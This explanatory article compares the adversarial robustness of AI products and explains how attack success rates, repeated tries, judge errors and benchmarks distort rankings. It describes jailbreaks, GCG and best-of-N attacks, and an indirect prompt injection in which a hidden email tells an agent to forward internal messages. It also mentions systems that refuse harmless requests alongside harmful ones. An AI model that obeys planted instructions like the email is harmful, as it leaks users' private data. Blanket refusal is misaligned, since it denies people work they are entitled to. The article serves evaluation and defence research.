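# Comparing the adversarial robustness of AI architectures across consumer, enterprise and embedded products

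## What is being compared when two AI products are attacked?

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as its makers intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. This is a harder standard than ordinary reliability. A product that gets one input in a million wrong is very reliable, but an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly. The problem predates the current generation of AI. According to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), researchers fooled spam filters in 2004, and two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks in 2013.

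People who buy, regulate or build AI systems often want to know which architecture best resists attack. "Architecture" can mean the design of the neural network or the arrangement of the whole product around it. A car's camera system, a chatbot and an office assistant that reads email all contain neural networks of different designs, and some designs may be tougher than others. But a shipped product combines the network's design with the arrangement around it and a good deal else.

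### Kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. Suppose a model $f$ correctly gives a picture $x$ the label $y$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no bigger than some limit $\varepsilon$, that makes the model's error $L$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

If the limit on changes to a picture is small enough, a person sees no difference. One common method, projected gradient descent, calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the model's error, takes a small step, brings the picture back within the limit if the step exceeded it, and repeats. The change can also be visible and physical. NIST describes black and white stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier and printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition.

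Chatbots face a different problem, the jailbreak, in which a user writes an input to obtain output that the system should refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the user is instead the victim of an attacker who plants instructions in a web page, an email or other material for an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) to read and follow. This works because a language model receives data and instructions as one stream of text. NIST likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

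Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they have the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal values, which the pixel-nudging method above requires. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs, but NIST reports that recent black-box methods can still fool image classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers without white-box access can also use a transfer attack, which they develop on one system, often a substitute they built themselves, and then try on another.

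In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular system and its defences to design the attack. Adaptive attacks matter when judging robustness claims because defences have repeatedly done well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. If a product has only faced old, generic attacks, resisting them is weak evidence that it is robust.

### Network designs

Network architecture is the design of the neural network itself. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes and finally to assign a label.

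A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens, which may be fragments of words or patches of an image. An operation called attention updates each token with information from other tokens, near or far, using weightings that the network computes anew for each input. Most well-known chatbots run on transformers.

A state-space model reads a sequence in order, updating a fixed-size summary at each token. Long inputs therefore take much less computation than in a transformer, but the model cannot go back to the original text for details the summary has lost.

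In a mixture of experts, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small selector inside the network sends each token to only a few of them, so most of the model's weights are not used for any given token.

A diffusion language model starts from blank or scrambled text and fills it in over several passes, working on many positions at once. An ordinary language model writes one token after another, from left to right.

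The five architectures overlap. Most large mixtures of experts are transformers, and most diffusion language models use a transformer to fill in text. "Transformer" and "mixture of experts" describe different features of a model, so one model can be both.

### The product around the network

A product's wrapper is everything it puts around its model: system prompt, filters, routing, tools, permissions, memory and control software. System architecture is how the model and the parts of the wrapper fit together, including what each part is allowed to access and do. The model and the wrapper can change independently. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, has an input check, a step that decides how to handle the request, a step that retrieves supporting documents, and an output check. The rules for all four are stored in configuration files outside the model, so a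 company can change either the model or the rules without changing the other.

Anthropic's Claude models are an unusually clear example of how much the product built around a model can matter. Anthropic releases its strongest model under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos is available to approved organisations and has looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair as "the same underlying model". For the previous version, 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded harmlessly to plainly harmful requests. The rate was 94.67% through the API (the interface that programmers use) with no system prompt, and 99.53% on the consumer website with a near-final version of the site's system prompt.

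So the rate of bad responses fell about elevenfold while the network stayed the same. The ranking also changed: Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% through the API, above Fable 5.1, and 98.54% on the website, below it. These were straightforward harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, so the results don't measure resistance to a determined attacker. Still, anyone who had tested Fable 5.1 in both places without knowing it was the same model could easily have attributed the gap to a better network.

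### One request, from input to effect

An example from Anthropic helps show where an injection attack can fail. A user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address.

An input filter, usually a smaller model called a classifier, checks the user's request first. It lets the request through, and rightly, because the request is innocent and the attack is sitting in the inbox. (Against a jailbreak, this same filter might have settled the matter.)

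Routing then determines which model answers. When the security company Gray Swan ran an injection benchmark on Fable 5.1, Anthropic's classifiers sent 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made little difference to the results, since attackers succeeded once in 1,653 runs on the older model and four times in 5,471 on the newer one. The difference could be larger in other tests.

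The chosen model also receives the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the vendor or customer. These may include an instruction to treat emails as information, not as orders. When the agent opens the email, some products check again. Anthropic, for example, runs probes on material that tools return before the model acts on it. If the hidden text gets past these checks, the outcome depends on whether the model has learned in training to ignore instructions that did not come from the user.

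If the training fails and the model tries to forward the messages, the tool permissions may still stop it. An agent with read-only access to the mailbox cannot send anything, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. If the permissions are looser, the product can still screen each proposed action. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, does this by default with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. An output filter on the agent's written reply would probably do nothing here, since the reply may be a good summary of the inbox. Finally, the control software, which is the conventional code that carries out the action, may reject unfamiliar addresses or ask the user to confirm.

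Deceiving the same model in the same way can therefore cause a serious leak or no harm. Other developers use similar layers of protection. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes protections on user inputs, tool interactions and final outputs, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that such combinations are increasingly common, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

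Not every product has every layer, and a layer with the same name can do quite different work. The table gives typical arrangements.

| Layer | Consumer chatbot | Enterprise agent | Car camera system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Screens the user's messages | Screens requests and sometimes documents and tool results | Checks for sensor faults; rarely looks for attacks |
| Routing | Picks a model by topic, subscription or load | Picks a model and the data sources to search | Usually fixed |
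| System prompt | The vendor's | The vendor's and the customer's | None |
| Model | Large language model on remote servers | Often the same model, through an API | Compact vision network on the car's own chip |
| Tool permissions | Few, such as web search | Email, files, databases, sometimes payments | None; the network only reports what it detects |
| Output filter | Screens text before the user sees it | Screens text and sometimes proposed actions | Discards detections with low confidence |
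| Control software | Displays the answer | Executes actions, asks for approval, keeps logs | Tracks objects over time, combines sensors, plans and brakes |

Injection can do the most harm through the enterprise agent, because it combines private data, outside material and the power to act. A chatbot with no tools can say something harmful but can't email anyone. In the car, the control software may matter more than the network. Stickers might cause the camera's network to miss a stop sign in one video frame, but the car may well stop anyway if the network detects the sign in the next dozen frames or the car has a map that includes it. If it does, the attack would count as a success in a laboratory test of the network but not in a test of the car.

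### What the scores count

The usual measure for image classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack matters because the measured figure is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst possible attack of the same size. A more thorough search might find harmful changes that the first one missed.

Papers on language models mostly report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. ASR and robust accuracy can rank two models differently on the same data. For example, a hypothetical classifier that is right on 90% of clean images and misclassifies half of those under attack has an ASR of 50% and a robust accuracy of 45%. A second that is right on 70% and misclassifies two-fifths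 of those under attack has a better ASR, at 40%, but a worse robust accuracy, at 42%.

The definition of ASR also includes the wrapper. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write a system's response to a prompt $P$ as $L(P;\phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for the system prompt, the sampling settings and the rest of the configuration. Changing $\phi$ may change the ASR. An ASR belongs to a configured system under a particular threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge, control and resources), and two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities.

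### The question about architectures and the question about products

Suppose that robustness $R$ depends on the network architecture $a$, the training data $d$, the safety training $s$, the model's size $n$, the wrapper $w$ and the attacker's effort $e$. Someone who asks whether one network architecture is more robust than another is asking about this difference:

$$R(a_1,d,s,n,w,e)-R(a_2,d,s,n,w,e)$$

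In words: would robustness change if only the architecture changed, and the training data, safety training, size, wrapper and attacker effort all stayed the same? A test of two shipped products measures something else:

$$R(a_1,d_1,s_1,n_1,w_1,e)-R(a_2,d_2,s_2,n_2,w_2,e)$$

Even the attacker's effort $e$ is equal here only if the testers deliberately make it so. A large gap between the products could be due entirely to architecture or not at all. The product that performs better could even have the less robust architecture, with better safety training more than making up for it.

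The causal question is hard to answer even for a laboratory that can train any model it wants. "The same size" is ambiguous for a mixture of experts, which can match another model in total weights or in weights active per token, but rarely in both. Running the same attack on two architectures also doesn't ensure equal effort. Researchers have refined many attacks on transformers, and rerunning those on a state-space model without adapting them could make it look more robust than it is. The answer may also depend on what is held fixed, because all networks are equally robust behind a filter that stops every attack.

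A more basic difficulty is that outsiders can't see most of the variables. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to chat products and to the matching APIs, and listed nine layers at which the two routes might differ, from input handling to the display of the answer. They could hold some layers constant and experiment with others, but they couldn't see the serving machinery or the exact version of the model, so they didn't blame the gaps they found on any single layer. They were measuring ordinary performance, but a tester who attacks the same products can't see these things either, and needs an experiment designed to separate the model's effects from the wrapper's.

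A buyer can mostly do without an experiment that compares network designs, because nobody deploys a bare architecture. A hospital choosing between two assistants will get the network, training, filters and permissions together, and it reasonably wants to know which bundle is harder to attack in the setting where it will be used. It can learn this directly from a good product test but not from an experiment on network designs, however well run.

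The drawback is that the bundle keeps changing. In June 2026, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. A robustness score from launch week therefore describes a version that was no longer available in July, though the product's name had not changed.

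## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Two testers can attack the same version of a product and correctly report very different attack success rates (ASRs). One may have tried once for each goal, while the other tried 100 times and counted the goal as reached if any try worked. In a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that researchers often compare ASRs that differ in ways like this, so many published claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger lack support.

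Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial as an analogy. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they treat the percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. Calling the new drug "better" also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, when side effects or cost may matter too. Now suppose the researchers had measured survival after two years on the new drug and after three on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but no more comparable. A competent medical study would not compare survival over different periods, but Chouldechova and colleagues found the equivalent in well-cited work on jailbreaks.

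### What the number estimates

An ASR is an estimate too. The tester tries some attacks in order to learn how likely attacks of that kind are to succeed. Three things fix this underlying probability: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals (which harmful requests an attacker might make, and how often each comes up), and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows. For a single try it is

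$$A=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal D}\big[S(L(\tau(P)),P)=1\big]$$

Here $P$ is a request drawn at random from the distribution of goals $\mathcal D$, $\tau(P)$ is the same request after the attacker has reworked it, $L$ produces the system's response, and $S$ equals 1 if that response meets the criteria. Nobody can observe $A$ directly, so a test replaces $\mathcal D$ with a finite list of requests and $S$ with a judge. The ASR is the share of those requests for which the judge reports success.

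Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year survival and three-year survival, for example, are not. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately estimates its own probability. An ASR can fail this requirement if the list of requests misrepresents the goals, or if the judge errs more on one system's responses than on another's. Even a precise measurement is uninformative if the definition of success is poor. In their example, a test that counted every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe could measure that rate perfectly and still provide no information about safety.

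The conditions of an attack can greatly change its success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing injection attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded in 81% of cases, on tasks held back during development. If one model is reported at 11% and another at 81%, the difference could therefore come from the attacks rather than the models.

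A chatbot and an email agent may need different attacks, but their attack success rates can still be compared if the testers define success, goals and the attacker's resources in comparable ways. Similarly, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it can apply one definition of toxic speech to both. Using an identical test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because if one developer's training data happened to include the test, its system will have an advantage unrelated to safety.

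### How repeated tries raise the rate

Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on the other tries. One try fails with probability $1-p$, two tries both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $k$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400. The rate rises because there are more tries, even though the system is no weaker on the last try than on the first.

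The position paper's main case study depends on this formula. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, generation exploitation, with the established greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported ASRs of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Huang and colleagues ran this search for 500 steps and then took one response. Their own attack left the request's wording alone and varied the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. They took eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 responses per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge.

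A request that works only 1% of the time would very probably succeed at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it generates during its search. Until someone runs that test, the figures of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show which attack is stronger.

They reran part of the experiment, taking 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every combination of settings. On the 13B model, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main setting for randomness). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. This can happen because an average doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. If two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do, the success rate is 20% both for single responses and after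 49 tries. If all ten succeed a fifth of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the rate after 49 tries is practically 100%. Raising the temperature shifted the model from something like the first pattern towards the second.

Measuring how much a jailbreak adds to a plain request requires giving both the same number of tries. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per goal, but their baseline was a single response to each unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries too, on Llama 2 7B Chat, and it succeeded on 83% of requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests to that model, and most of the others succeeded on less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a temperature of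 2.0, far higher than most people would choose.

Nguyen and colleagues later tried the same idea at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response to each of 50 unaltered requests, the ASR for Llama 2 7B was 0%. With 100 responses to each, it was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge, and one author's informal reading put it at about 42%. Repeated tries evidently work at ordinary settings, though less well than the 0.83 suggests. Some of the reported successes will be judging errors, which also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly reports success on 1% of failed tries would, after 50 tries, report success on about 40% of goals even if every try had failed. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current products.

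Some papers use "Top-1 ASR", a common label for results from several tries, to mean the success rate of the best single prompt, while others use it to mean the share of goals that at least one prompt achieves. If an attacker has five ready-made prompts and ten goals, and each prompt works on a separate pair of goals, the first measure gives 20% and the second gives 100%.

### Why equal numbers of tries may not settle the matter

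The formula applies to one goal at a time. When applied to an average across goals, it overstates the success rate after repeated tries, unless every goal is equally hard. In CAISI's experiments, five hijacking tasks had an average success rate of 57% after one try and 80% after 25 tries. The formula would predict almost exactly 100% after 25 tries if given the 57% average. The tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty, with some succeeding within a few tries and others failing on most or all of the 25.

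The formula can also be wrong for a single goal, because tries are often not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. By contrast, a sticker on a road sign may appear in 30 video frames, but if it fails to fool the car's camera in one frame, it will probably fail in the next, so 30 frames amount to far fewer than 30 independent tries.

To allow for differences in difficulty, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each goal's $p$ as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of goals that still hold out after a large number of tries $N$ is then approximately

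$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The exponent matters most. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, making four times as many tries halves the share of goals still holding out. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, it cuts that share by only about 13%.

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can therefore depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request worked less well on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts the random alterations were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of goals, against 75% for the trained model. Each ranking is correct for its number of attempts. The ranking of two products could change in the same way, so a comparison at one number of attempts may not hold at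 another.

Feng and colleagues' method can estimate the result of testing a product 1,000 times per goal from only 100 tries. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, its estimates were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Applying the formula directly to each goal's observed success rate is simpler, but those estimates were off by 12 points. This simpler method underestimates the danger because it treats any goal the attack failed to achieve in the first 100 tries as impossible to achieve.

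### Products with different attempt budgets

In a hypothetical comparison of two products, a single try succeeds 1% of the time against product A and 3% against product B, and every goal is equally hard.

| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| System B | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A tester who makes 100 tries against A and 10 against B will report ASRs of 63% and 26%. Each try is three times as likely to break B as A, so A is more robust at any equal number of tries, but the reported rates make B look much stronger.

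If the tester chose those numbers of tries, the comparison is a mistake. But if B itself stops people after ten tries, 26% is the right figure for an attacker with one account. It then describes the product, including its limit on tries, rather than the model alone. The figure also depends on how easily the attacker can get more accounts, since ten accounts with ten tries each bring B's rate back to 95%.

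Real products limit attempts in several ways. A sharp increase in a customer's API use can trigger rate-limit errors, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but this total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so attackers may be a small part of it. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic has also begun asking some users whose activity looks fraudulent or abusive for a government ID and a live selfie, which should make a second account harder to get.

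Attack success rates also depend on sampling settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, for programmers who use Claude through OpenRouter, explains that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related settings. An attacker can still repeat a request but can't increase the randomness the way Chouldechova and colleagues did with Llama 2. None of these limits apply to an open model running on the attacker's own computer.

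Account limits are less effective against indirect prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. Someone who emails the same hidden instruction to 1,000 companies gets an attempt against every agent that reads it, without logging in to anything. An enterprise agent and a consumer chatbot may face very different numbers of attempts even if they run on the same model.

### Whether the test requests represent the goals

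Even when testers match the number of tries exactly, a poor set of requests can give a misleading result. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests to cover 16 categories of forbidden use, based on the policies of large AI providers. Without any jailbreak, they reported success rates from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and 80% or more in some categories. These rates overstate how unsafe the models are, because not every request is for something forbidden. One request under "adult content" asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

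Chu and colleagues wrote that jailbreaks had their highest ASR in the political category, over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy probably in force at the time, which forbade campaigning and lobbying that might harm others, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. They found that complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

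Many of the requests were questions about whether the model *could* do something, and left out details such as the candidate or the audience. When asked for help with a large number of campaign posts, Meta's Llama 3 asked for more information. It refused the one clear violation, a request about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. A model that followed the policy perfectly could have scored badly on this test.

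Comparisons between categories are also hard to interpret because nobody has calibrated the categories for difficulty. If a model fails more often on adult content than on hate speech, the adult requests may have been easier to comply with. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when the requests reflect what users of a deployed system ask, since the rates then describe real use.

The problem extends beyond one set of requests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open models through five benchmarks, all based on providers' usage policies. They measured how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Agreement was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. The benchmarks apparently use similar definitions of helping with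 fraud but different definitions of a privacy violation. A claim that one product protects privacy better than another may therefore depend mostly on the choice of benchmark.

A single score can also combine several different abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the results of 81 AI models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results better than any model they tried that assumed a single general tendency to refuse. Two products with the same HarmBench score could therefore have quite different weaknesses. About a quarter of the items concern copyright, which may not be a priority for a hospital choosing an assistant. Three other sets of requests they considered were too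 easy to show differences between the AI models, which passed 92% to 94% of items on average.

Averages also don't reflect how much harm each success would do. One of CAISI's five hijacking tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal a user's files and demand a ransom for them. Both tasks count equally towards the 57%. An agent that always sent the email and never stole the files would have the same average over those two tasks as one that did the reverse.

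### When one success is enough

Some red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, doesn't need a valid ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that seeks only to show that a flaw exists or to find problems nobody had thought of. A single success is enough for such work. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the discovery mattered whether the technique worked every time or one time in 50.

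But counting such discoveries is not a reliable way to rank products. If testers have found five flaws in one product and two in another, the first may be less secure, or more people may have tested it.

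## How do judging errors and refusal habits distort a ranking?

Even when two products face the same requests and the same number of tries, the person or program deciding which attacks worked can make different mistakes on each product. A product can also score well because it refuses harmless requests along with harmful ones, or because it doesn't understand the attack.

### How an equally accurate judge can favour one system

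Let $\alpha$ be a system's true ASR, the one a perfect judge would report. Two rates describe how a real judge behaves. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge reports as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly reports as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the ASR a tester should expect is

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

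In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's responses, against 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's:

$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46$$

$$0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60$$

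The judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors, although misses lower the measured attack success rate (ASR) and false alarms raise it.

Something like this happened with Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023. Two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often marked its unusual style of safe response as harmful. They rarely made this error with the other models tested. Some attacks can cause similar errors by adding strings of nonsense to a request, which may lead the model to produce a garbled answer that the judge mistakes for compliance.

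False alarms matter most for the most robust systems. If no attack works, $\alpha$ is zero and the expected ASR equals the FPR, so a judge with an FPR of 0.30 would give a perfectly robust system an ASR of 30%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge's two types of error cancel out at only one true success rate. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, that rate is 75%, and the judge overstates lower rates and understates higher ones.

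### Correcting for the judge

If the two rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true success rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{E[\mathrm{ASR}]-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the first system this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for the second (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5, as they should. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the judge does better than guessing, meaning that the TPR exceeds the FPR.

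To estimate the two rates, people have to label a sample of responses. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, narrowing the corrected figure to a range of ten points takes about 200 labelled responses. Estimating the rates once and using them for every system saves work, but it can widen a false gap between systems. If a tester applied the average TPR of 0.83 and the average FPR of 0.23 to the two systems above, the "corrected" success rates would be 38% and 62%. The correction divides the gap by 0.60 (0.83 minus 0.23), so the false gap between two equally robust systems would grow from 14 points to 23.

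*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that sharing the rates in this way can reverse a ranking. When two models answered biology questions, the shared correction ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence. The test measured ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to attack, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

A reported ASR of zero needs checking too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions. If such a judge reports no failures, there may be none or it may have missed them all, and only independent labels can show which.

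### Changing only the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects the ASRs reported by Garak, a widely used open-source program that automatically attacks language models. They collected about 23,000 responses from Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini across 25 categories of attack. They used the language model Grok 4.1 to judge the same prompts and responses in place of Garak's own judges, most of which are simple rules such as searching for particular words.

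Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. To estimate which was right, Erez and colleagues had a third judge, GPT-5.2, check the responses in those 22 categories. Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 was itself imperfect, agreeing with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of a sample of 200 responses.

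The reported ASRs could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is an upper limit on the error, not a measured change. If Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree on a third of responses, the ASR can move by the full 33 points only if every disagreement goes the same way. The ranges were about as wide for all three models, but that doesn't show that the ranking is reliable, because their width depends only on how often the judges agree. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, equal judging accuracy still produced a 14-point gap between equally robust systems.

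*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labellers, who rated 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. It then tested four judges on a sample in which half the responses were harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. When the attack was a plain harmful request, one widely used judge correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

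These figures make judges look worse than they would in a typical test, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But a reported ASR counts flagged responses, and people judged only 1,437 of these 6,642 to be harmful. Using several judges did not reliably fix the problem, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

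The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. One of the five, best-of-N, sends many random variations of a request, so false alarms accumulate. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after adjustment for false alarms.

### Comparing each system with itself

Another approach is to measure how much worse each system gets under attack. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does this with paired tests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight systems 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. They sent each request both as written and reworked with jailbreaks. They ran 12 attacks but excluded one from the analysis because of a problem with the judge.

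The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share under attack:

$$\text{Resilience Gap}=\text{safe}_{\text{plain}}-\text{safe}_{\text{attack}}$$

Across all eight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on adversarial ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For violent crime, they rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. A test that used only plain requests would have made violent crime look like the safest category, even though it had the largest gap.

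Pairing removes some of the judge's error. If the TPR and FPR are the same with and without the attack, then

$$\text{measured gap}=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\times(\alpha_{\text{attack}}-\alpha_{\text{plain}})$$

A constant false-alarm rate cancels out when two systems are compared, though the measured gap is still smaller than the true one. In practice, error rates probably vary, because jailbreaks produce coded text, stories and odd formats that are harder to judge.

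On a sample labelled by people, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all of them were safe, but this one flagged only 18.65% under attack. Using the rates to correct that figure would give an impossible unsafe rate of about −42%. The labelled sample was probably harder to judge than the benchmark's typical responses.

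Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to compare systems. That is reasonable if the judge makes similar errors on all eight systems, which they acknowledge may not be the case.

### Systems that looked safer under attack

Three of the five larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe responses less often under attack than without it. This was surprising because MLCommons had reported that all 39 models tested on an earlier version of the benchmark did worse under attack than on plain requests. But the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the contrast doesn't show that newer models have become immune to attack.

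Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations. The systems may really be robust, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. They may have failed to understand the reworked requests. The judge may have failed to understand disguised answers, or the text-generation settings may have affected the results. The results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Chance may also have contributed, since an unsafe rate of about 11% on 264 plain requests has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way.

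The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. This is weak evidence that small models are less robust, partly because there were so few systems. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate the prompts for one attack, and the testers had used it when choosing attack settings, so its gap may be too large. The systems also differ in developer, age and safety training, any of which could matter more than size.

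The cutoff between small and large systems also affects the average gap. Systems with up to 31 billion parameters were counted as small, but Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, was counted as large. Counting it as small would have brought the small group's average gap below 16 points.

### Refusing everything, or understanding nothing

A system that refuses every request will have an ASR of zero, whether or not it can recognise harm. To check whether it can, a tester can send it harmless requests in the same format as the attack.

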